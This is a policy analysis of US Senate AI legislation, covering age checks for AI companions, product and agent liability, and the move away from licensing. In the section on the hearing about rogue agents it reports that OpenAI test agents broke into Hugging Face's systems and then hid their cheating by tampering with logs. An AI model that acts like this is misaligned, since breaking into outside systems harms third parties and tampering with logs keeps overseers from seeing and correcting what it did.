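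The technology industry has focused on the risk that data collected for age checks will be stolen. Before the committee vote, Amy Bos of NetChoice, an industry group, warned that the bill would create "honeypots ripe for cybercriminals", according to Roll Call. The committee extended the bill's data-security duties to the outside firms that perform age checks. EFF says hackers have repeatedly breached such firms. These rules reduce the amount of data at risk, but companies must repeat the checks, which gives them a reason to keep some of it. Congress could reduce the risk further by requiring companies to delete identity documents after each check and keep only the result.

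Some adults would also fail the age check. EFF pointed out that millions of Americans lack a current government ID or an account at a major bank. The substitute allows other commercially reasonable methods but doesn't require companies to offer them. Neither version gives adults a right to appeal if the system mistakes them for minors. A company could owe up to $250,000 for skipping the check but nothing under the bill for wrongly rejecting an adult, so a cautious company would reject people in doubtful cases.

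Stricter age checks also intrude more on privacy. ITIF argues that the most accurate methods, such as ID checks, create the greatest risks for adults, and that young people can easily get around many of the other methods. The substitute's standard of "reasonable certainty" allows some mistakes but does not specify how many.

### Parental consent and helpful uses

The substitute does not resolve the objection about parental consent because, like the original bill, it does not let parents consent to their children's use of AI companions. ITIF argues that parents should decide, because 13-year-olds differ from 16-year-olds and two 16-year-olds can differ from each other. EFF describes "significant hurdles" for parents who want their teenagers to use companions, which understates the rule, since parents have no way to permit it.

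A parent could verify her own age and let her son use her account. The bill would punish neither of them, but the company would treat the boy as an adult, so he would lose any protections it had designed for younger users. A system of parental consent could have kept those protections in place.

Supporters doubt that parents can supervise these products. Megan Garcia, for example, could not read her son's last messages even after his death. A parent cannot give informed consent to unpredictable conversations that she may never see. A ban also protects children whose parents lack the time or technical skill to manage an account. These arguments support strong default protections for everyone, but they do not justify denying any say to a parent who knows the product well.

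ITIF also worries about losing benefits such as tutoring, coaching, emotional support and practice in social skills. It says most young people do not confuse a companion with a friend. That claim is compatible with the Common Sense Media survey, but the survey did not measure whether the teenagers who used companions socially were better or worse off.

Before the committee vote, EFF warned that the bill could stop a student from getting help with algebra or a teenager from returning a purchase through a shop's chatbot. The amended bill largely addresses both examples, because ordinary tutoring and customer-service bots would need no age check. ITIF is therefore wrong to describe it as a ban to keep children "off chatbots entirely". Minors would mainly lose access to role-play characters, tutors with strong personalities, and chatbots for practising friendship or talking through feelings.

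Representative Blake Moore, who leads the House version, hopes the ban will steer minors towards more in-person contact. Some teenagers would probably spend the time with friends or family, but an isolated teenager might have nobody to turn to, and the bill provides no counselling or other support in place of the chatbot.

### Vague terms, penalties and state laws

Civil liberties groups told the Senate that the bill's language was too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. EFF called the original definitions of "chatbot" and "companion" unconstitutionally overbroad, meaning they covered too much protected speech along with whatever Congress could lawfully restrict. The committee addressed much of this objection by limiting age checks to companions, but left terms such as "emotional disclosures" undefined.

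EFF's remaining concern is how companies would respond to that uncertainty. Because the committee raised the maximum penalty, small developers might block all young users or remove conversational features rather than risk it. Large companies can pay lawyers to classify their products and defend those classifications, so EFF concluded that the original bill would strengthen the biggest companies. The substitute lowers compliance costs by letting developers rely on age information from app stores and operating systems, but it doesn't exempt small firms or let developers correct a first mistake without penalty.

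The uncertainty does not affect the two criminal offences, because they apply to all chatbots and do not use the term "companion". A clearer definition of the term would therefore help companies without weakening the bill's rules on sexual conversations or encouragement of suicide. Congress could, for example, limit the definition to chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship and exempt short expressions of sympathy.

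ITIF also complains that the amended bill leaves companies facing a patchwork of state rules. Like the original, the amended bill preserves state laws that are at least as protective. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. New York's legislature passed its own companion ban for minors in June 2026, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The federal bill would preserve a state ban like this if it met that standard, but a successful First Amendment challenge to either ban would threaten the other.

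### Rival Senate bills

Other senators proposed ways to protect children without a complete ban. The CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) relies on parental controls set by federal law. Senators John Curtis (Republican, Utah) and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855) on 23 June 2026. It would create a federal framework requiring chatbot providers to put child safety and privacy first and give parents more power, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

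Andy Kim (Democrat, New Jersey) and Jon Husted (Republican, Ohio) have a bill that includes parental safeguards. It would also prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children, as News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reported in July.

| Bill | Main tool | Who or what would protect the child |
|---|---|---|
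| GUARD Act | Ban | An age check that keeps minors out of companions |
| CHATBOT Act | Parental control | A parent, using controls that federal law requires |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Design duty, with support for parents | The provider, under federal safety and privacy rules |
| Kim–Husted bill | Design duty and parental safeguards | Limits on the chatbot's behaviour, with a parent's help |

The GUARD Act would end the 15-year-old's conversations with the pirate captain. A parental-control law would let his mother allow, limit or stop them. Under the Kim–Husted bill, the chatbot could presumably keep telling him stories as the captain, but it could not flirt with him or encourage him to hurt himself. The Kim–Husted restriction is closer to what Garcia asked Congress for than the GUARD Act is.

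These alternatives could also weaken the GUARD Act in court, because under strict scrutiny a company could cite them as less restrictive ways to protect children. The government would then have to show why parental controls or limits on chatbot behaviour would not work, perhaps because parents do not use the controls or because chatbots break their own rules in long conversations.

A parental-control bill would satisfy ITIF more than EFF. Ambrose recommended better parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. Mullin (2026), writing for EFF in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, argued that Congress should not prescribe how every family manages a teenager's use of AI. EFF prefers privacy laws that protect everyone and targeted enforcement against companies that cause harm. Parental controls also raise a smaller version of EFF's privacy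 objection, because a company may need to establish which user is the child and which adult is the parent.

### From introduction to the Senate calendar

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act with Blumenthal, Katie Britt, Chris Murphy and Mark Warner as cosponsors. Seven more senators had joined by 10 December 2025, including the conservative Republicans Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Mike Lee of Utah, according to *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), from Hawley's office. The version the committee reported in May 2026 lists 19 cosponsors, 13 Democrats and six Republicans. Including Hawley, a fifth of the Senate was sponsoring the bill, while the testing bill had added only Blackburn as a cosponsor.

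The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026. Senator Hawley's office said parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the vote. Medill (2026) reported that Hawley told the committee their stories and argued that no profit could justify destroying families. On 11 May the bill went onto the Senate's calendar as number 406.

Moore and Valerie Foushee's House companion, H.R. 8623, made less progress. Congress Docket recorded only its introduction and its referral to the Judiciary Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, both on 30 April.

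Hawley demanded that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, hold an immediate vote on the GUARD Act and threatened to force one, according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*. If any senator objected to passing the bill by unanimous consent, Hawley would need 60 votes. The bill had 20 sponsors.

Meanwhile, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a package of child-safety bills that takes the parental-control approach to chatbots. Birnbaum (2026) reported in August, in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, that the package would require AI companies to offer "family accounts" through which parents could manage a child's access. The package gave Thune another bipartisan chatbot measure, one that senators could vote for without accepting a ban.

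That package faces its own difficulties in the House, which passed a different set of online safety bills in June. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the House version "toothless", partly because it did not require technology companies to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors.

In November, senators hoped to pass some child-safety legislation as part of the annual defence policy bill, which Congress usually treats as essential. The Senate's package of amendments included a bill from Hawley and Dick Durbin to let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) did not list the GUARD Act among the measures under consideration. Mollenkamp also reported that a bill on sexually explicit deepfakes had passed the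 Senate in January but that the House had not yet taken it up, so the GUARD Act might have stalled even after a successful Senate vote.

No Senate vote on the GUARD Act had been reported by early December 2026. The act had advanced further than the data and testing bills, but it would lapse unless both chambers passed the same text before 3 January 2027. Durbin, a cosponsor, is retiring that month. Most of the other cosponsors are Democrats, whose party will then control the Senate, so a new version could start with considerable support in the majority.

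## Liability for harm caused by AI products and agents

The GUARD Act would punish chatbot companies but give families no new right to sue them. Hawley has backed three other proposals that would expose AI companies to lawsuits over harm they cause. He introduced a 2023 bill on Section 230 with Blumenthal, and he partnered with Dick Durbin on the AI LEAD Act of 2025 and with Chris Murphy on a 2026 plan for AI agents.

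### The Section 230 bill of 2023

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993) on 14 June 2023, three months before their framework. Blumenthal called the bill "the first step in our effort to write the rules of AI" in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, published by Senator Hawley's office.

The US Senate's *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (2023) would add one paragraph and one definition to Section 230. An online service could no longer use Section 230 against a civil claim or criminal charge, under federal or state law, if the conduct behind it "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service. Services would keep their separate protection for removing objectionable material in good faith.

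The bill would remove the Section 230 defence without creating a new right to sue. If a chatbot falsely told a user that a local builder had a fraud conviction, the builder could sue for defamation and the company could not cite Section 230. The builder would still have to prove the ordinary elements of defamation, including that the statement was false and that the company was at fault.

How much this would change depends on whether Section 230 already covers a chatbot's answers. Section 230 does not protect a service from liability for information that the service is responsible for creating, "in whole or in part". If the chatbot composed the sentence about the builder, the company is probably at least partly responsible for it and so is already unprotected. The company would have a better argument for protection if the chatbot had only quoted a web page.

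Axios' *Bipartisan bill denies Section 230 protection for AI* (2023) reported that legal experts and lawmakers had questioned whether AI-created works would qualify for immunity. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, assumed that they do, warning in *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* that the bill could "stop the next digital revolution before it starts". That warning makes sense only if AI companies have immunity now. If they don't, the bill would mainly spare plaintiffs from having to argue that Section 230 doesn't apply.

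The word "use" could extend the bill further, to statements written by people. If a forum's generative AI tool accurately translated a member's defamatory Spanish post, the victim could argue that the claim involved the use of generative AI. The forum might then lose its Section 230 protection for an accusation that a person had made. TechFreedom's *Eliminating Section 230 for AI Puts All User Generated Content at Risk* announced a letter opposing the bill from a coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union and EFF. The signatories thought the bill oversimplified a complex issue and "would threaten freedom of expression, content moderation, and innovation", according to Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023).

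On 13 December 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. He argued that it only made large companies "liable like any other company" and let parents go to court on the same terms as anyone else. According to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023), Ted Cruz objected, which was enough to block passage. The bill never got past introduction, according to Tech Policy Press' *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act*, and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

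### Developers and deployers under the AI LEAD Act

Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) on 29 September 2025, the same day that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the testing bill. The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) names only Durbin and Hawley, so Blumenthal was not an original cosponsor.

The Act would apply a federal version of product liability, the area of law that lets people sue over exploding tyres and unsafe medicines, to AI systems. It sets no threshold for computing power, and its definition of an AI system covers almost any software that uses algorithms to make or assist with predictions, recommendations or decisions. That would include navigation apps as well as frontier models.

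A **developer** is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, for their own use or someone else's. A **deployer** is anyone who uses or operates one, including a person at home. A company that runs its own model as a public chatbot is both.

The developer would normally be liable. A deployer would take on the same liability if it caused the harm by intentionally misusing the system, or if it made a substantial modification. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that alters the system's purpose, function or design and that the developer neither authorised nor could reasonably have anticipated. Changes that only reduce risk do not count.

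A deployer could also be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. This could be hard on small firms. If a shop built its help bot on a model with downloadable weights and the model's Chinese developer ignored the lawsuit, the shop could be liable for defects in a model it had no part in designing. It could try to recover the money from the developer, but that would often be hopeless because the developer would still be insolvent or out of reach.

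### Four grounds for a claim

A plaintiff could rely on any of four grounds, and would have to prove the case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not to be true:

- **Defective design:** the developer did not take reasonable care over the design. The plaintiff normally has to identify a reasonable alternative that would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and show that the product was not reasonably safe without it. No alternative is necessary if the design was "manifestly unreasonable".
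- **Failure to warn:** the developer did not take reasonable care to give adequate instructions or warnings about a risk that it knew of or should have foreseen. It need not warn about a danger that is obvious to ordinary users, but the Act presumes that no danger is obvious to a minor.
- **Breach of express warranty:** the product did not match a specific promise or factual claim that the developer had made about it.
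- **Strict liability:** the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used it, or misused it in a foreseeable way. The developer is liable even if it took all possible care.

On every ground, the plaintiff must also show that the failure or defect was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause closely enough connected to the harm for the law to hold the developer responsible. Harm includes physical injury, damage to other property, financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress.

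The Act defines design to include both the choice of training data and "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in a system. A developer therefore could not defeat a claim just by showing that it did not intend its model to have a dangerous ability.

The line between the negligence and strict liability grounds is unclear. The rule about alternative designs refers to the negligence ground but uses the phrase "unreasonably dangerous", which comes from the strict liability ground. A plaintiff who could not identify a better design would argue that strict liability does not require one. If courts agreed, most plaintiffs would have little reason to try to prove negligence, which is harder.

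### An example of a claim

A woman asks a pharmacy's chatbot whether she can take two medicines together. The chatbot tells her she can, and she ends up in hospital. The pharmacy had licensed the underlying model from an AI developer, which sells it for answering health questions.

She first needs a record of the conversation, because the same model might give a correct answer the next time someone asks. Her doctors also have to show that the combination of medicines, not the condition she was taking them for, made her ill.

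For a design claim, her lawyers might argue that the developer should have made the model check its answers against a database of drug interactions. Suppose an expert tests both versions on 1,000 similar questions, and the original gives 20 dangerous answers while the alternative gives two. This is good evidence that the alternative would have reduced the risk, and it also supports her case on causation, since the database would have prevented nine in ten of the dangerous answers.

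If the alternative had still given 12 dangerous answers, her case would be weaker. The risk would have fallen by 40%, but she would still have had a 60% chance of receiving a dangerous answer, so a court might find that the better design would probably not have saved her. This calculation treats all 20 questions alike, and she could improve her odds by showing that the database contained her two medicines.

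Against a failure-to-warn claim, the developer would argue that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. That argument would be harder to make if the plaintiff were 17. If the developer had advertised that pharmacists check every answer, she could claim breach of warranty without proving carelessness. Under strict liability, the developer's testing and good intentions would be irrelevant, but she would still have to prove that the model was defective when the developer sold or distributed it.

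Because the pharmacy had used the model as the developer intended, it could ask the court to dismiss it from the case, as long as the developer was also a defendant and could pay. If the pharmacy had secretly removed the developer's restrictions on medical advice, the plaintiff could argue that this was a substantial modification and that the pharmacy was liable too.

The developer might also raise a First Amendment defence. Hawley and Durbin wrote a finding into the Act that it sets product liability rules "without implicating expressive speech", but a congressional finding cannot settle the constitutional question. Reason magazine called free speech protection for AI companies legally ambiguous. The Act does not mention Section 230, so a developer could still try to use it as a defence unless Congress also passed something like the 2023 bill.

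### Who could sue, and where state law stands

Individuals could sue in federal court, alone or as a class, and so could the US attorney general and state attorneys general. They could seek damages, legal fees and court orders. Only the US attorney general could seek civil penalties, and the Act does not set the amount.

This list does not include companies, although the Act's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer" and the Act defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation. Under a literal reading, Hugging Face could not have used the Act to sue OpenAI over the July 2026 break-in.

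The Act would help some families sue companies that have tried to keep their claims out of court. It would bar terms of service that waive rights, rule out a forum or unreasonably limit liability. The mother who testified as Jane Doe in 2025 faced compulsory arbitration and a $100 limit on liability, and she could have challenged both under the Act. People would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. For minors, the four years would not start until they turned 18.

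The Act would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, if the lawsuit was filed afterwards. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that this raises concerns about due process and fairness. A developer could be liable under rules that did not exist when it designed its product, although many states' product liability laws already impose similar duties on makers of other goods.

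The Act would override state law only where the two conflicted, and states could keep or pass stronger protections. Companies would therefore still face different rules in different states, which they would not under the Senate draft of September 2026.

Before offering their products in the United States, foreign developers would have to appoint an agent there to receive legal papers. The attorney general would keep a public list of these agents and could ask a court to stop a company that had not appointed one. The requirement would make it easier to start a lawsuit, but it would not guarantee that a company with no American assets paid the damages. A court order would do little to stop people sharing a model whose weights were already online.

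The child-safety group Fairplay supported the Act, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Reason objected that the bill would make companies spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their tools and weaken the United States in its competition with other countries. Policy Soup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview* showed that the bill was still in the Judiciary Committee.

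### The hearing on rogue agents

The break-ins of summer 2026 raised a problem that the AI LEAD Act does not handle well. Several of its legal tests depend on whether a product was defective when the developer sold or distributed it, so they are poorly suited to an agent that causes damage during a company's internal testing.

On 29 September 2026 Hawley announced a plan to make AI companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. The next day he held a hearing of a Homeland Security subcommittee he chairs. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Sam Altman declined to attend. Roll Call reported that OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday.

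Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described the Hugging Face attack to the senators. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. They then spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained that this is hard to handle under criminal law because the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, and Congress wrote it with human hackers in mind. If nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, prosecutors may have no one to charge. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, likewise said in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) that agents could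 do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law."

Weil's statement is convincing for crimes that require intent, but too broad for civil law. Ohm told the senators that victims might already have negligence and product liability claims under state law, and that regulators could use laws against unfair or deceptive practices. But he expected years of confusing decisions and preferred a clear statute. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and is not seeking damages. OpenAI said the suit was "completely without merit".

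According to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Ohm proposed letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking law when an agent commits a cyberattack. That law already lets some victims sue, but they have to show that the defendant violated it, which again raises the problem of intent. Ohm also proposed strict liability when agents cause serious physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

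Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove what went wrong inside a company whose systems they cannot inspect. Porcaro (2026) made a broader case for strict liability in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*. American courts already apply it to ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting with explosives, because some danger remains however careful people are. Porcaro argued that advanced AI likewise creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove.

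The comparison is stronger for agents with hacking skills than for AI in general, since most uses of a language model don't endanger anyone's network. A strict rule would also make a careful developer pay as much as a careless one for the same accident. That may be fair to the victim, but it could discourage useful products whose makers cannot get insurance. Ohm's version reduces this problem by covering only the gravest harms, though it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

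### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Murphy presented their AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, but it is unclear whether they formally introduced it. Graham reported that they had, but Hawley's press release, which Targeted News Service carried, said they had "announced" it, and LaCasse wrote that they planned to introduce it.

The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Chinese-language summary by 葉 (2026). A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy warned that executives might go to prison.

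The rule for developers is stricter than Hawley's phrase "reckless design" suggests. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, but the rule's "should have known" wording sets a negligence standard. Negligence is a common basis for damages but an unusual one for prison sentences, and defendants would surely challenge it. Congress could keep the negligence standard for civil claims and require recklessness for crimes.

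In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents might be able to hack, because it was testing that skill. The dispute would be over whether it had taken reasonable care to contain them. Stanciuc reported that a draft bill from Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, described the draft as a way to make it easier for third parties to sue.

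The Trump administration also says it favours liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety depends on making creators "liable for what they build and generate". But he and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. They and Hawley therefore disagree about whether existing law covers agents. Ohm's testimony supports Hawley on hacking.

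### Liability compared with testing

At Hawley's hearing, Blumenthal urged senators to support the testing bill, which Hawley also sponsors. The two men were emphasising different tools rather than opposing each other.

Liability needs no new agency, budget or staff of expert testers. It also covers harm that the testing bill would miss, such as an accident with a model below the computing threshold. The Hawley–Murphy bill would apply even to an agent that a company had not released, unlike the testing bill's ban. Companies would have to judge for themselves which precautions were worth taking. This suits AI because it changes faster than regulations do.

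A company has a financial reason to take precautions only if it expects to pay for the harm. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would prevent an attack that has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The safeguard prevents $20 million in damage on average, so a company that expects to pay in full should buy it. If victims can prove only a quarter of their losses, the safeguard saves the company only $5 million on average, which is less than it costs.

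Proving who caused the harm can be difficult. According to press reports that Porcaro cited, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. A small business with no security staff might never find out whose agent had broken in.

Liability is least effective at preventing catastrophes. A developer worth $2 billion cannot pay for $50 billion in damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent a $50 billion disaster than a $2 billion one. Compensation also cannot undo deaths. The AI LEAD Act does not require developers to carry insurance. Such a requirement would at least make more money available for compensation and give insurers a reason to check their clients' precautions.

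Testing could reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. The testing bill allows a developer to ignore an alarming report, but liability would make doing so riskier, because the report would be strong evidence that the developer knew of the danger. The AI LEAD Act might also help a plaintiff, because it treats a product as defective if it breaks an applicable safety law, and a court might decide that the testing bill is one.

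For this to work, victims would need test results that the Energy Department would not have to publish. A plaintiff could ask a court to order the developer to hand over its copy of the report, but might not get the classified parts, which could include the most important evidence about an agent's ability to attack other systems.

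## Why the agenda moved away from licensing

The 2023 framework would have let a public body refuse a company permission to develop or sell certain AI models. None of the three joint bills of 2025 would create that power.

| | 2023 framework | Data bill | Testing bill | GUARD Act, as reported in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of "sophisticated" general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses | Anyone who uses a person's data or copyrighted work in commerce | Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | Companies that offer chatbots to the public |
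| What they must do | Get a licence, test models, report incidents | Get express consent first | Join a testing programme and hand over materials on request | Keep minors out of AI companions, verify ages, give notices |
| Who enforces | A new oversight body and private plaintiffs | The people affected, in court | The Energy Department runs the programme, but the bill names nobody to impose fines | The US attorney general, with state attorneys general able to seek injunctions |
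| Penalty | Not specified | At least $1,000 per successful plaintiff, plus possible punitive damages | At least $1 million a day | Up to $250,000 per violation or offence |
| Can release be refused? | Yes, by implication, if the body refuses a licence | No, though a court could order a company to stop using the data | Only if the developer fails to cooperate | No, but minors may not use companions |

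The senators dropped licensing but proposed other rules that some AI companies would find more burdensome. The data bill's consent rule would effectively ban training on much of the open web, whereas a licensed developer could presumably have kept using it within whatever privacy rules Congress set. The GUARD Act would bar companies from offering AI companions to anyone under 18.

### The change of government

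Republicans won the White House and the Senate in the 2024 elections. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. In July the administration published its AI Action Plan, which FedScoop described as putting innovation and the removal of barriers ahead of guardrails. When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the data bill that same week, Axios wrote that members of Congress were turning to data and copyright at a time when regulating the technology itself seemed "like a distant goal".

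John Thune, the Senate's new majority leader, said in June 2025 that the way to lead in AI was "a light touch" from government, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Shoots Down 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulations*. A bill to create a licensing agency would have needed Thune to give it floor time and Trump to sign it.

But the licensing plan had stalled long before. The senators announced their framework on 8 September 2023 and introduced no licensing bill in the almost 16 months before that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, although Democrats controlled the Senate and Biden was president throughout. Blumenthal had hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* (2023), and in September 2024 he was still promising to release the text very shortly.

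The election cannot explain that delay. A more likely cause is that the framework left the hardest questions open, such as the grounds for refusing a licence. In response to the framework, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that policymakers would have to define key elements before they could license AI firms appropriately. A bill would have to include the definitions that the one-page framework could leave for later.

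The testing bill also makes White House opposition a less likely explanation for the move away from licensing. The bill would order a government department to draw up options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation, and a president who opposed regulation could veto it as easily as a licensing bill. Hawley also has a habit of breaking with Trump and other Republicans, according to Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026), which described him as a possible presidential candidate in 2028.

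When they announced the testing bill, neither senator said that the election had made licensing unachievable. In a description they gave Axios, they contrasted the bill with proposals that "would take a hands-off approach to AI", presenting it as opposing the move toward deregulation rather than conceding to it.

The election may have mattered more because it changed which senator led the partnership. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee that held their AI hearings in 2023. Since 2025 Hawley has held a chairmanship instead, and he is the lead sponsor of all three joint bills. Hawley listed licensing last in the principles he published in June 2023, while Blumenthal was still calling for a licensing regime 15 months later. Licensing would probably have become a lower priority under Hawley's lead, whoever was president.

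This evidence is circumstantial, since the order of sponsors does not show who wrote a bill. Hawley's office calls the chatbot bill "Senator Hawley's GUARD Act", but a press release from Blumenthal's office is titled *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*.

### The fight over state AI laws

In spring 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped state and local governments from regulating AI for ten years. Because it was a reconciliation bill, it needed only a simple majority in the Senate rather than 60 votes.

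Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee replaced the outright ban with a requirement that states pause their AI regulation to qualify for a share of $500 million in federal AI infrastructure money, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). Hawley had opposed the House version, and his spokesperson confirmed that he was planning an amendment with Democrats to remove the Senate version. Hawley called the moratorium "terrible policy" and a "huge giveaway" to some of the worst companies, PYMNTS reported.

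Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn. It would have cut the pause to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Blackburn withdrew her support less than 24 hours later. Critics said the exemptions were weaker than they looked, because the compromise could still have stopped states from enforcing rules that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reported.

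On 1 July 2025, during a 27-hour session, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Hawley was an early and outspoken opponent of the moratorium, but the successful amendment came from Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

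The margin exaggerates how many senators wanted AI regulation. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium after his deal collapsed, and Thom Tillis (Republican, North Carolina), the only senator who voted to keep it, opposed the whole budget bill. Senators could also vote to let states keep their laws without supporting a federal one. In Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* (2025), Eric Kashdan of the Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group, said he hoped the "unequivocal rebuke" would motivate members who wanted to regulate AI.

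MacKenzie wrote in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* that the moratorium had threatened children's online safety laws and protections for artists and creators. Cruz's compromise had tried to exempt much the same subjects. The moratorium's opponents ranged from the Teamsters union and the civil rights organisation NAACP to the National Association of Evangelicals, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025).

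A senator who wanted a bill that could pass had reason to write one about children or creators. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the data bill 20 days after the vote and the GUARD Act less than four months after it. Both bills address harms to people Congress can identify, such as the novelist whose books a company copied or the mother whose son died. Licensing is meant to protect people from accidents that have not happened yet, so its supporters have no comparable victims to point to.

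However, the data bill had a more immediate trigger in Hawley's hearing on pirated books. The senators introduced it five days later, and Hawley's office linked it to the hearing. The explanation also does not fit the testing bill, which they introduced between the other two bills and which concerns loss of control, weapons and infrastructure. Hawley attacked the moratorium as a gift to technology companies but did not describe the later bills as a lesson from its defeat.

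Child protection still had an advantage a year later. In September 2026, NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* listed it as one possible area of agreement in a Congress divided over whether to regulate AI at all. Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, had predicted that preemption would be among the hardest issues to settle.

### Which committee received each bill

The Senate refers bills to committees by subject, so how a senator drafts a bill affects which committee gets it. The data bill, which would create a tort, and the GUARD Act, which would add crimes to the federal criminal code, went to the Judiciary Committee, where both senators sit. The testing bill, which would create a government programme for a technology industry, went to the Commerce Committee, where neither sits and Cruz decides what comes to a vote. Cruz's priority there was to override state AI laws,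 according to Raw Story.

Drafting mattered especially for the chatbot bill, the GUARD Act, because more than one committee handles child safety online. The Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, approved its own child-safety package in 2026, with parental controls for chatbots. If Hawley and Blumenthal had written the GUARD Act as a set of consumer protection rules, it might have gone to that committee.

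Committee power helps explain how the bills fared after introduction. The Judiciary Committee advanced the GUARD Act unanimously, while the testing bill remained in the Commerce Committee. But the data bill had not advanced by June 2026 either, despite being in a sympathetic committee.

A wish to avoid Cruz's Commerce Committee is a weak explanation for why the senators replaced licensing with testing. A licensing bill would probably have gone to Commerce, but so did the testing bill, so the same wish would have given Hawley and Blumenthal a reason to drop compulsory testing. The Romney group's licensing bill went to Commerce in December 2024. Neither senator has said he drafted a bill to reach a friendly committee, but senators rarely announce this, so their silence means little.

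### Whether licensing had lost its supporters

Licensing had respectable support in 2023, including from Sam Altman, though IBM and Google already opposed a new oversight office. In June of that year, CSET's executive director told a House committee that the government might need a new agency to check how companies used AI and "to license AI software".

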